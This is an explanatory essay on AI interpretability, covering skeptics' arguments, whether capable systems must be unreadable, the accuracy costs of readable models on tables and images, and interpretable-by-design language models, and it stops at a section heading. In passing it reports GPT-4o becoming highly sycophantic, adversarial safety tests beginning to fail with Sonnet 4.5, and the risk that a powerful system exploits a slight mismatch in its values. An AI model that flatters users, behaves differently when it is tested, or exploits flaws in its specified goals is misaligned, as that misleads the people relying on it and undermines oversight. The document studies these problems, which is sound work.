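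Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that interpretability research has a poor record, and describe its returns as "roughly nonexistent". A 2020 study found that one kind of saliency map barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the model it was supposed to explain. In 2021 researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT whose apparently clear meaning disappeared when they tried a different set of sentences. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down instead, by finding patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and strengthening or suppressing those patterns.

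The compression argument is a strong objection to short explanations of an entire model, but attribution graphs have a narrower scope. The Dallas graph explains one answer, so it can leave out what the model knows about French cooking. The argument does apply to a guarantee that a model will never deceive people, because that guarantee would have to cover unusual cases too. The top-down alternative is hard to distinguish from the steering that Nanda's team now recommends. The two sides disagree more about what the field should have done over the past decade than about what it should do next.

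*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) responds to several kinds of skeptics. Some think neural networks are too complex to understand. Potts replies that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. "Built" overstates people's role, because they design the training and not the mechanisms that come out of it, but the ability to repeat any experiment exactly is a real advantage. Other skeptics cite Sutton's Bitter Lesson, and Potts replies that studying models can lead to methods that scale better. For example, researchers who examined how language models track word order found weaknesses in the original scheme, and the improved versions helped make today's very long inputs possible.

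Potts conceded that interpretability had not yet done much for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed it without examining any circuits. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging how dangerous a model was, he would rely on massive adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for when such tests began to fail. They began to fail within months, with Sonnet 4.5, and a steering vector made from two prompts partly repaired them.

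## Would any capable system end up unreadable?

Advocates of interpretable-by-design AI assume that neural networks are unreadable because of how engineers build them, so a different design could avoid the problem. Their opponents argue that any capable system has to hold a vast number of facts and exceptions, which will be hard to read whatever the system is made of. The opponents' view rests on one theorem, some history and a lot of intuition, and people have concluded more from the theorem than it proves.

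### Writing facts down or learning them

The 2025 online discussion of Yudkowsky's complaint about inscrutable matrices opened with a dilemma. If someone builds a readable AI, either the programmers wrote a fact such as "tires are usually black" into the source code or they didn't.

If programmers write down what a system needs to know about tires by hand, they have to include that there are many kinds, that some aren't black, and that black ones stop looking black when they get muddy. With everything else there is to know, the code would become too long for anyone to follow. If they don't write these facts down, the program has to learn about tires from data. The learning program may be short and clear, but what it learns will be huge. GPT-3's learning algorithm, for example, was fairly simple, but it produced 175 billion parameters that nobody can read.

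Replacing a neural network with another kind of model doesn't obviously make the system readable. From each arrow in a causal diagram with 175 billion unlabelled arrows, a reader would learn only that one numbered node connects to another with a weight of, say, 0.034. The system couldn't simply be much smaller either, because an average adult knows about 20,000 words, and a model with 175,000 parameters would have fewer than nine for each word.

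The dilemma rests on intuition, though GPT-3 is a real example of its second half. The argument's weakest step is the inference that nobody could follow something because it is very long, since people read very long encyclopedias one article at a time.

### Cyc and XCON

The closest thing to a test of the first half is Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense by hand. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reported that about 100 person-years of work had produced roughly a million statements, such as that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table.

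The team immediately ran into exceptions. People can usually see each other's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery, and they can see neither in total darkness. The team handled this by linking each statement to the contexts where it holds, such as weddings or supermarket trips.

Good organisation also kept Cyc much smaller than it might have been. To cover about a thousand occupations, the team wrote one rule that two occupations are more or less separate unless one is a kind of the other, plus about a thousand rules such as "surgeons are doctors". Writing a rule for each pair of occupations, such as "surgeons are rarely masons", would have taken nearly half a million rules. So the size of a system depends on how its designers arrange knowledge as well as on how complicated the world is.

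Lenat put off machine learning because he thought a program learns only at the edge of what it already knows. The hand-written statements were supposed to let Cyc start learning by reading in the mid-1990s. It never reached that point, although the project grew to about 30 million statements and cost around $200 million. Cyc never competed on public benchmarks, and its known commercial uses were fairly ordinary. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes one at the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could ask Cyc for patients with a particular complication. It was meant to find suitable candidates for clinical studies and give a clear chain of reasoning for each.

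Cyc became vast, as the dilemma predicts, but it failed because it wasn't capable enough, and there is little sign that its individual statements became unreadable. It was also a single, secretive project that relied on hand-written statements, so its failure is little evidence about readable systems that learn. Marcus argues in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that somebody still has to achieve what Lenat attempted, even if they don't use Cyc.

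XCON, a program the computer company DEC used to configure computer systems, is better evidence that hand-written systems can become hard to understand. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that it grew to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of the rules changed every year. It still worked well enough, but it became harder and harder to change. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor) says that large rule-based systems have this problem partly because their developers usually don't specify well what each rule is for. A maintainer can read a rule without knowing what will break if it changes. XCON was tiny compared with Cyc, let alone GPT-3. But DEC responded by designing a new rule language, so its engineers apparently thought a better format would help.

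### Matrices as the most readable option

The blog post *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (1a3orn, 2023) argues that matrices may be the most readable of the known routes to general intelligence. Animals on distant branches of the evolutionary tree became intelligent by growing more neurons. Engineers spent years on specialised programs for tasks like translation and image recognition, but neural networks overtook those programs within a few years. Intelligence therefore probably requires a huge number of simple connected units. Among such systems, artificial networks are unusually convenient to study because their parameters are in a file that anyone can copy. Neurons in a brain fire at different times, and just measuring the strength of their connections could be a massive undertaking.

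This argument from history rests on a small sample. Brains and artificial networks are the only known routes to general intelligence, so being the more readable of the two means little. Evolution also works through small changes and never selected for readability. It produced legs rather than wheels, but engineers don't conclude that vehicles need legs. 1a3orn accepts that the history isn't proof, and that people can suggest ways to make current systems more readable.

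The second part of the argument is that a model needs something like an understanding of the whole world to predict all human writing, because people can write about anything that exists or could exist. 1a3orn is highly confident that any model that predicts text as well as today's networks, whatever its form, will also be very hard to interpret at first.

Readers raised two good objections in the comments on *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*. One was that the claim covers every possible model, and among all the programs that predict text as well as GPT-4, some are very likely simpler. But a simpler program might exist without anyone being able to find it. As 1a3orn points out, many neural networks have an exact equivalent in the form of a decision tree. Each neuron that replaces negative sums with zero works like a yes-or-no question, and once all the questions have answers, what remains is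 a plain weighted sum. With enough inputs, 300 such neurons allow

$$2^{300} \approx 2 \times 10^{90}$$

combinations of answers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Methods that build decision trees directly would never find a tree like that.

Another reader thought the readable approach was slower but not hopeless. Programmers used to hand-write rules for judging chess positions, and these worked reasonably well before neural networks replaced them. The rules might have kept improving, but nobody can check this because people stopped working on them.

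The world's complexity also can't fully explain why networks are hard to read, since the same knowledge can be easier or harder to read depending on how a network stores it. When Shi and colleagues rotated the directions representing two features by 45°, both neurons lost their simple labels, although the features stayed the same. Complicated subject matter may make some difficulty unavoidable, but current networks could still be much harder to read than their subject matter requires.

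### A short program that grows into noise

*Glass box learners want to be black box* (Wyeth, 2025) discusses the hope of finding a short, elegant program for intelligence. Wyeth thinks such a program is possible, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. In that case, it isn't clear that starting from a short program would make the result any safer. Wyeth calls the argument intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical support.

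Some of that support comes from an argument about compression. A perfectly compressed file looks random, because any visible pattern could be used to shorten it further. If understanding something means compressing it, a system that understood a great deal would look like noise from outside.

Perfectly compressed data looks like noise, but a useful system doesn't need to be perfectly compressed. Trained networks aren't, since engineers routinely store their parameters with a quarter of the original bits and lose little accuracy. Data that looks like noise can also still be readable. A zip file of a novel looks random, but anyone with the right software can recover the novel. Neural networks are hard to read because nobody has the equivalent software for them.

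### Legg's theorem

Wyeth also cites a proof from Legg (2006), *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, which considers programs that are given the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. Such a predictor *learns* a sequence if, from some point on, every prediction is correct. It can use as much time and memory as it needs.

The *complexity* $K$ of a sequence or a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The sequence 010101… has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A sequence of a million coin flips followed by endless zeros has a complexity of around a million bits, because the program has to contain the flips.

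Legg proved that if a predictor $p$ can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to $n$, then

$$K(p) > n - c$$

where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $n$ or $p$. In other words, a predictor that can learn everything up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. The proof is short.

1. Take any predictor and construct a sequence to defeat it, by making each digit the opposite of what the predictor guesses from the digits so far. If it always guesses 0, the sequence is 1111…. If it guesses 0 first and then always repeats the last digit, the sequence is 1010….
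2. The predictor gets every digit of this sequence wrong, so it never learns the sequence.
3. A program can print the sequence by running the predictor and flipping each guess. Flipping takes only a few extra instructions, so the sequence has a complexity of at most $K(p) + c$.
4. If the predictor can learn everything up to complexity $n$, the sequence that defeats it must be more complex than $n$. Therefore $n < K(p) + c$.

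Making the predictor guess at random doesn't help, because the sequence can use whichever digit the predictor is less likely to guess.

The theorem applies to predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, but an AI only has to deal with the world it is in. The theorem therefore doesn't support one participant's conclusion in the 2025 discussion that AI will inevitably become more complicated, and so harder to interpret, as it gets better. Even a tiny predictor can learn a complex sequence. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns a sequence of a million coin flips followed only by 0s, because it is right about everything after the flips.

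Legg also showed that the sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute. If some program can compute the $n$th digit of a sequence in fewer than $2^n$ steps from some point on, then a single short predictor can learn that sequence. After seeing $n$ digits, the predictor runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each and uses the first one that matches those digits to predict the next. This is hopelessly slow, taking up to about $6 \times 10^{60}$ steps after 100 digits. A practical AI has to store a lot of what it could in theory work out again, because working it out would take too long. That is a good reason to expect it to be large, but it is separate from Legg's theorem, which sets no limit on the predictor's running time.

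The theorem also applies only to what the predictor contains before it sees any of the sequence. A system can learn the colour of tires from data, so that knowledge wouldn't count. Wyeth gets around this by treating a trained language model as the predictor, because it goes on learning from the text people give it. Its parameters then count. But the theorem puts a high minimum on their complexity only if the model can learn every sequence up to a high complexity, and nobody has shown that any language model can.

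A proof that capable systems must be complex wouldn't prove that they must be unreadable. In a telephone directory with a million names and random seven-digit numbers, the numbers alone contain about 23 million bits, and no program can make them much shorter. Yet anyone who knows the alphabet can look up a number in a few seconds. Complexity in Legg's sense rules out a short description of the whole directory, but the directory can still have good order, an index, and entries that people can read one at a time.

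In the same paper, Legg also showed that once $n$ is large enough, probably around 1,000, no one can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity $n$. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and print the predictor it was about. That predictor would then have a short description, which contradicts the first theorem. This is a problem for people who hope to prove things about their AI, but it concerns only one very demanding property. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a controller keeps a reactor's temperature near its target.

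### Smaller models

Even if every capable system is complicated, it could still matter how complicated. Suppose a neural network needs 5,000 parameters for some task, and a model made of named variables and probabilities needs five. The second is clearly easier to read. But if they need a quadrillion and a trillion, people can't read either model.

Real cases suggest that the advantage disappears while systems are still fairly small. Doctors can look through all 56 graphs in the pneumonia model, but DEC's engineers were struggling with 6,200 rules. Smaller models can therefore help Rudin, whose examples are small tables of facts, much more than someone who wants a readable general-purpose AI.

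People maintain some very large readable models, such as the physics in a video game engine or Pixar's software for simulating light, although no single person may understand all of the code. But these models describe parts of the world that follow compact laws. Nobody has comparable laws for etiquette, or for how a mathematician guesses which method to try.

### Readable goals and unreadable knowledge

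Another reply draws on the older hope of building an AI with separate parts for beliefs, decisions and goals. An AI much more capable than people would have to know things that people don't understand, so they could hardly read all of its beliefs, but its goals and decision rules might be far simpler.

Some forms of reinforcement learning already use one data structure to predict what will happen and another, the value function, to score how good a situation is. Each may be opaque, but people at least know to examine the value function when they want to know what the system favours. 1a3orn supports separating the two and training them so that corrections to one don't alter the other, but expects limits, because smarter animals seem to have more general-purpose brain tissue. A reader who had studied the brain disagreed, pointing out that its parts do much the same jobs in the same places from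 person to person.

Decision rules could be readable in a similar way. In a Bayes net, arrows between variables show which ones directly influence which others, and a standard algorithm works out what some known values imply about the rest. If researchers found that a neural network was internally running this algorithm on a huge Bayes net, they would count that as great progress, even if they couldn't read the net. An engineer who uses a Bayes net from the start already has this knowledge. The variables may still not mean what their labels say, but that is a separate problem for any model with named parts.

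A chess program like AlphaZero has a readable goal that fits on one line, which is to win and avoid losing. To choose a move, it also needs to estimate how likely each position is to lead to a win, and it uses a neural network to do this. Those estimates depend on a great deal of chess knowledge and are as opaque as the network that produces them, so reading the goal wouldn't explain why the program gave up its queen.

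A one-line goal is also much harder to write for an AI that acts in the world. One participant in the 2025 discussion hoped to find the values inside a trained network and replace them with readable ones. That would require solving the familiar problem of matching the network's concepts to human ones, and a powerful system could exploit even a slight mismatch. The idea that goals can be separated and read is therefore still mostly an intuition, supported by small systems in which programmers built in the separation.

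### Storing what a system learns in a known format

Designers could require a learning program to store each concept in a format they chose, so that people could look up any entry, even among a billion. This possibility challenges the assumption in the second half of the dilemma that learned knowledge will be a mess. A reader of *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* imagined a version of ChatGPT written entirely in clear code, with a chess engine, an algebra package, a rhyme checker and a giant list of facts. Changing the entry for where penguins live from Antarctica to Canada would move them from its poems about Antarctica to its poems about Canada. People couldn't write that much code quickly, but another program might be able to.

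Nobody has a method for producing such a system. *Research Agenda* (2025), a plan for producing standalone world models, offered bounties for flaws found in it. One reader replied that the plan seemed to need a revolution in program induction, which means getting computers to work out programs from examples.

The format is also hard to choose in advance. Lenat's team began Cyc with a format that listed the properties of each thing. They found it awkward for simple statements like "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things at once, and for statements about what one country believes another wants. They moved to a more expressive language based on formal logic, which they could do because they were writing the knowledge themselves and noticed when something didn't fit. A learning program confined to an unsuitable format might predict badly, or it might store the missing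 information under labels that mean something else.

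## What interpretability costs in accuracy on tables and images

It is hard to settle by argument whether every capable system must be unreadable, but on many ordinary tasks researchers can train a readable model and an opaque one on the same data and compare their accuracy. Most of these comparisons use tables with named columns, such as age and income. Images are a harder test because a single pixel means nothing by itself.

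### Rules, points and curves

The three-line model for predicting arrest is a *rule list*. It applies the first rule that fits a person and ignores the rest. Older programs built such models greedily, choosing the condition that looked best at each step and never revisiting it. Rudin complains that they might use 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS avoids this by ruling out whole groups of lists at once. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and gets 33 per cent of cases wrong. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$ per rule, its score is 0.36, and lower is better. If the first two rules of another list already get 35 per cent of cases wrong, their score is 0.37. Later rules can't undo those mistakes, so CORELS can discard every list that starts with those two rules.

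A *scoring system* gives people whole-number points and adds them up. Doctors have long made these by hand. An algorithm called RiskSLIM learned one for predicting arrest within three years of release from prison:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 on release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over on release | −1 |

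A total of $s$ points means a risk of $1/(1+e^{1-s})$. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, has 2 points and a risk of 73 per cent. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression tends to give a less accurate model, so RiskSLIM searches directly for the best whole-number weights between −10 and 10, with a penalty for each fact it uses.

A *generalized additive model*, such as Caruana's pneumonia model, replaces the points with curves. Ignoring the heat maps for pairs of facts, the model adds a constant to the patient's values on the curves to get $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the risk. In a made-up example, the constant is −2, a patient's age adds 0.8, low blood pressure adds 0.3 and asthma subtracts 0.4. The total is −1.3, which gives a risk of $1/(1+e^{1.3})$, or 21 per cent. Without the misleading asthma term, the total is −0.9 and the risk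 is 29 per cent.

Training can build the curves out of small steps. Each round picks one fact and one threshold, such as age 65, and slightly raises or lowers the score of everyone above it. The steps for age add up to a staircase that people can plot. This curve can fall steeply and then level off, as the risk of arrest does with age, whereas a linear model can only fit a straight line.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) thinks Breiman believed that accuracy and simplicity conflict because his simple models were mostly linear models and trees grown by CART, a greedy program he had helped write in 1984. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, but he was grading CART's trees and not the best possible tree, which takes far more computation to find than he had.

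### Results on arrests and credit

COMPAS is the most famous comparison. On the Florida data, Rudin reports that the three-line list and COMPAS have similar rates of both kinds of error. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid got by with even less. Their logistic regression used only age and number of previous convictions, and it was right about 67 per cent of the time, against about 65 per cent for COMPAS. (ProPublica's figures of 63 and 59 per cent covered only the people whom COMPAS had rated medium or high risk.)

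This is a good argument against paying for COMPAS, but a weaker one against opaque models in general. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin herself notes that it isn't a machine learning model. Dressel and Farid's test of a flexible, non-linear method is more relevant. They gave it seven facts, and it did no better. All of these models are wrong about a third of the time, presumably because an arrest depends on many things that no form records.

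Credit data gave a similar result. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict default and then explain it. One team, which included Rudin, submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. A later decision tree for the same data, described in slides by Rudin and colleagues, has seven leaves, or possible endings, and is right 72 per cent of the time. The best black box reached 73 per cent. The difference is small, but it means 100 more correct predictions per 10,000 applicants, which might matter to a bank.

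Comparing models on a fixed table can also understate the value of a readable one. Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using records that went back to the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. But engineers could read the simple models and point out mistakes in the records, and correcting those mistakes improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did.

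### The Rashomon argument

Rudin and her colleagues have a theory of why simple models do so well on such data. Breiman had noticed that very different models often fit a dataset about equally well, and named this after *Rashomon*, a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the *Rashomon set* as all the models $f$ in some class for which

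$$\hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta$$

Here $\hat{L}$ is the error on the training data, $\hat{f}$ is the best model in the class, and $\theta$ is how much worse a model may be and still count as good. With $\theta = 0.01$ and error measured as the share of wrong predictions, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best.

If the set is large, a simple model is likely to be in it. Semenova and her co-authors illustrate this by treating the simple models as a random sample of the complex ones. If 1 per cent of the complex models are good, the chance that 500 simple ones include at least one good model is

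$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.99$$

If only one complex model in 10,000 is good, the chance drops to about 5 per cent.

They admit that the random sample is artificial. Real simple models share the same limits, so they can all miss the same pattern. For example, no additive model with pairwise terms can represent an effect that depends on three facts at once. The more realistic version of the theorem therefore also requires that every complex model have a simple model close to it, and that a small change in a model's predictions cause only a small change in its error.

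The argument concerns error on all future cases, so nobody can check directly whether it applies. Rudin and colleagues suggest running several very different algorithms as a rough test. If they all score about the same, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model is worth searching for. The search may well fail if their scores differ.

### Why noise helps simple models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how noise leads to simpler models. Noise here means that people with identical entries in the table can have different outcomes.

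1. Noise makes measured error less reliable. Take a model that is wrong 10 per cent of the time and flip 20 per cent of the outcomes at random. The model is now wrong in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26 per cent of cases. With 500 cases, the typical chance variation in its measured error rises from 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points.
2. A flexible method has many models to choose from, so it becomes more likely to pick one that merely got lucky on the training data. It then does worse on new cases.
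3. Analysts notice this when they test on data they held back, and switch to a simpler class of models. In tests on four datasets, the best depth for a decision tree fell as the researchers added noise.
4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models are close to the best one, so there is more choice and perhaps an even simpler model. The researchers found this pattern on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

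The argument explains a lot about arrest and loan data, but it has two limits. First, the chance variation in step 1 shrinks as data accumulate. With 50,000 cases it is only 0.2 points, so a flexible method can pick up subtler patterns without fitting noise. Second, step 4 compares simple models only with each other. The claim that they match complex models depends on the analyst finding in step 3 that simplifying improves the results, which has to be tested each time.

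*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, a 2024 paper on which Rudin based her keynote, adds that many models can do well even without noise if the groups they need to separate are far apart. It also explains that a simple model generally does lose accuracy when it imitates an opaque model instead of predicting real outcomes, because the opaque model's outputs contain no noise.

### Benchmarks where opaque models win

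The best evidence against Rudin comes from a public benchmark, *TabArena*. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets, kept the 51 they judged realistic, and trained about 25 million models. One method they tested, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), is an additive model with pairs, like Caruana's. Its main rivals are *boosted trees*, such as CatBoost, which add up many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. An EBM works similarly but limits each tree to one or two facts so that people can plot the result.

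The table below shows six of the datasets. The first three use AUC, where higher is better, and the others use typical error, where lower is better. The linear, EBM and CatBoost columns show scores for tuned models, and "Best" is the top score of any method. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error is than the EBM's, counting error as 1 − AUC for the first three datasets.

| Prediction | Linear | EBM | CatBoost | Best | Error reduction |
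|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default on a home-equity loan | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.801 | 1% |
| Default on a credit card | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.785 | 0.788 | 2% |
| Whether a driver accepts a coupon | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.843 | 0.852 | 23% |
| Strength of concrete | 8.16 | 4.43 | 4.23 | 4.12 | 7% |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section | 4.75 | 1.96 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 45% |
| A measure of protein structure | 5.19 | 4.23 | 3.40 | 2.91 | 31% |

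Rudin is basically right about credit. The EBM is within 0.005 of the best method, and most of the improvement over a linear model comes from using curves, which people can still read. She would be wrong about wing noise and protein structure, where the best opaque model removes a third to a half of the remaining error. The coupon data fit the theory poorly. They concern human choices, which ought to be noisy, and they come from a 2017 paper on readable rule sets that Rudin co-wrote, yet opaque models have a clear lead. This may be because the appeal of a coupon depends on several facts together, such as the kind of shop, the time of day and who is in the car.

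Opaque models have improved considerably since then, and the leading methods are now pretrained networks. Developers train one network on a huge number of artificial tables generated from random chains of cause and effect. To predict defaults, a bank gives the network data on its past borrowers, including their outcomes, and on a new applicant. The network outputs a prediction without changing its parameters. This approach is even harder to interpret than an ordinary opaque model, because the bank never gets a separate credit model that anyone could examine.

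In September 2026 the developers of one such family reported in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that their strongest version had the highest rating on TabArena overall and in each of four subsets. By November other pretrained models had overtaken the standard version. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give results for 99 methods, including these:

| Method | Elo rating | Average error reduction still possible |
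|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained) | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| CatBoost, tuned | 1,389 | 16.9% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| Linear, tuned | 949 | 34.6% |

Elo is a rating system from chess. A method rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 10 datasets out of 11. By their ratings, CatBoost should beat the EBM on 73 per cent of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM on about 99 per cent. But Elo counts only wins, so a lead of 0.002 on home loans counts as much as nearly halving the error on wing noise. The last column is more informative because it shows the average difference between each method and the best method on each dataset.

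On that measure, the EBM's shortfall grew from 15.0 per cent in the 2025 results to 21.2 per cent in November 2026, while CatBoost's grew from 7.8 to 16.9 per cent. Part of the increase may be luck, since the best of 99 results will be a fortunate one on some datasets. But Kumo-Tabular, a single method, gets within 4.4 per cent of the best results, so most of the gap looks real.

Rudin wrote in 2025 that huge neural networks hadn't made real progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". The 2025 credit results support her. The 2026 averages don't show whether the new models gained much on that kind of data or mainly on problems like wing noise. They might gain on both. Analysts normally simplify a model because a flexible one overfits a small table, but a pretrained network has already learned from other tables which patterns are plausible. Erickson and colleagues found that pretrained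 models did especially well on small datasets.

TabArena is an imperfect test of Rudin's claim. It excludes datasets with obvious ethical problems, so it has nothing like COMPAS. It also gives every method the same fixed table, which leaves out the kind of correction that helped in New York. Still, anyone who says that a readable model loses no accuracy now has to show it for the table in question.

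### Prototype networks

Nobody can write a useful rule about a single pixel in an image, so designers who want a readable model have to decide what form its explanations should take. They can copy the way birdwatchers justify an identification, by pointing to parts of the bird and comparing them with typical examples.

In 2019 Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues, including Rudin, built ProtoPNet, a network that does this. An ordinary image network first turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers. A *prototype layer* then compares the patches with ten stored examples of each species, each taken from a training photograph. The closer the match, the more points the species gets. In an example from the slides, the clay-colored sparrow gets 2, 1, 1 and 0.5 points for a bird's match with four of its prototypes, such as its head and throat, for a total of 4.5. The network picks the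 species with the most points.

These points are part of the calculation, not a separate imitation of it. But the network that turns patches into numbers is still opaque, and two patches that it treats as similar may not look similar to a person. Later researchers tested for this problem.

Chen and colleagues compared six versions of the interpretable network ProtoPNet with ordinary networks of the same design on photographs of 200 bird species. ProtoPNet identified the species correctly between 76 and 80 per cent of the time. Depending on the design, its accuracy ranged from 2.9 percentage points above the ordinary network's to 3.5 points below.

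### Concept bottlenecks

In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed making a network name what it sees before it decides. In their *concept bottleneck model*, one part of the network looks at the image $x$ and estimates a list of concepts $\hat{c}$ that people have chosen. Another part predicts the answer $\hat{y}$ from those concepts alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(x) \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The bird model used 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. The model for X-rays of arthritic knees used ten, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. A doctor who disagrees about a bone spur can change that one value and see a new prediction immediately. An ordinary network has no such value to change. The drawback is that people have to label the concepts in the training images.

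The two parts can learn separately or together. Separate training makes the first part predict concepts and nothing else. Joint training minimises

$$\text{error on the answer} + \lambda \times \text{error on the concepts}$$

which lets the concepts shift slightly if that helps the final answer. It can also let them carry extra information that their names don't mention, which researchers call leakage.

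The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays, where the typical error in grading severity was 0.42 for the jointly trained bottleneck and 0.44 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the ordinary network was right about 82.5 per cent of the time and the jointly trained bottleneck about 80 per cent. The separately trained bottleneck, which keeps most strictly to its named concepts, was right about 76 per cent of the time, more than six points below the ordinary network.

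Labelling concepts by hand is impractical for large collections of images, so in 2023 Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues had a language model propose the concepts and used a network trained on captioned pictures to detect them. This let them build a bottleneck for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The bottleneck model was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the ordinary network it started from. Both are far below the best image models, which pass 90 per cent. The comparison therefore shows how much accuracy a given network loses when a bottleneck is added, but doesn't show that a readable model can match the best opaque one.

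### What makes the cost small or large

Rudin emphasizes whether the inputs are already meaningful and how noisy the outcome is. Both matter, but neither is enough to predict how much accuracy a readable model loses. The wing-noise table has only five inputs, including air speed and the angle of the wing, and engineers understand all of them. A readable model still does badly there because the sound depends on how the inputs combine, and because wind-tunnel measurements contain little random error to hide the difference in accuracy.

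Noise alone doesn't favour simple models. Rudin classes language with vision as a problem without noise, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair, but the next word in a sentence is often unpredictable. Large networks still predict it far better than any simple model, because they have trillions of examples from which to learn subtle patterns despite the noise, whereas a court may have data on a few thousand defendants.

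Accuracy seems to depend most on whether the human-readable form can represent what determines the outcome. Ten concepts were enough to grade knee arthritis, probably because doctors look for the same signs when they grade it. The 112 bird concepts left out some details that separate similar species. Nobody has a list of concepts that would cover everything in ImageNet, let alone everything people write about.

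Before committing to a readable model, a designer can roughly estimate the loss in accuracy by training an opaque one as well. If the gap is small, as with credit, there is little reason to use the opaque model for decisions about people. If the gap is large, the readable model is missing something that improves prediction, and the designer may be able to identify it and add it, as Rudin's team did with mammograms.

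## Language models built to be interpretable, and what they cost

A few curves or a table of points can't replace a language model. Designers who want a readable one put constraints on parts of the network instead. In a 2026 survey, Gao, Meng, Zhou and Pan sort these designs into five families:

- *Functional transparency*: build the model from parts whose mathematical form people can follow, such as the curves in an additive model.
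- *Concept alignment*: tie parts of the model's internal activity to concepts that people have named.
- *Representational decomposability*: keep the internal activity in separate pieces, so that people can examine what each one contributes.
- *Explicit modularization*: divide the work among modules with identifiable jobs.
- *Latent sparsity induction*: train the network to use few connections, or few active neurons at a time.

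Concept alignment extends the concept bottlenecks that researchers had already tried on images of birds and knees. At the 2025 ICLR conference, Chung-En Sun and colleagues presented bottlenecks for language models. For classifying text, the bottleneck worked much as it does for images. Generating text was harder, because a short list of topics and moods doesn't contain enough information to produce a sentence. Their text-generating model therefore had unnamed units alongside the units for named concepts, and training discouraged the unnamed units from carrying information about those concepts. At the same conference, Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues presented bottleneck models for proteins, which treat a chain of amino acids as a kind of text. Their largest model had 3 billion parameters, and they reported performance comparable to that of ordinary protein models.

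A bottleneck makes one layer readable. Leo Gao's group at OpenAI wanted to read the calculation itself, and tried sparsity.

### Training with almost no connections

In an ordinary, or dense, network, nearly every parameter is nonzero. Each neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, so the network can spread a concept over many neurons without needing extra connections. If each neuron may have only a few connections, spreading a concept uses up connections that the network needs elsewhere, which should make superposition less likely.

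In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models with a limit on the number of nonzero weights. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each layer's tables, ignoring signs, and set the rest to zero. For example, if a table holds 0.90, −0.40, 0.05 and 0.02, and half the weights can be nonzero, the last two become zero. The next step still computes a change for all four, so if the third weight rises to 0.50, it replaces the second. Training therefore determines which connections exist as well as how strong they are. The models started dense, and the researchers gradually tightened the limit over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end.

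They also let only about a quarter of the activity values at each point be nonzero. They kept one dense part, a table of how likely each word fragment is to follow the one before it. Anyone can look up an entry in this table, and because of it the sparse part doesn't have to store common pairs.

The models were far more limited than a chatbot. They were trained only on Python code that other OpenAI models had written for the purpose, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. Most had eight layers and could process at most 256 word fragments at a time.

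### Finding the circuit for a task

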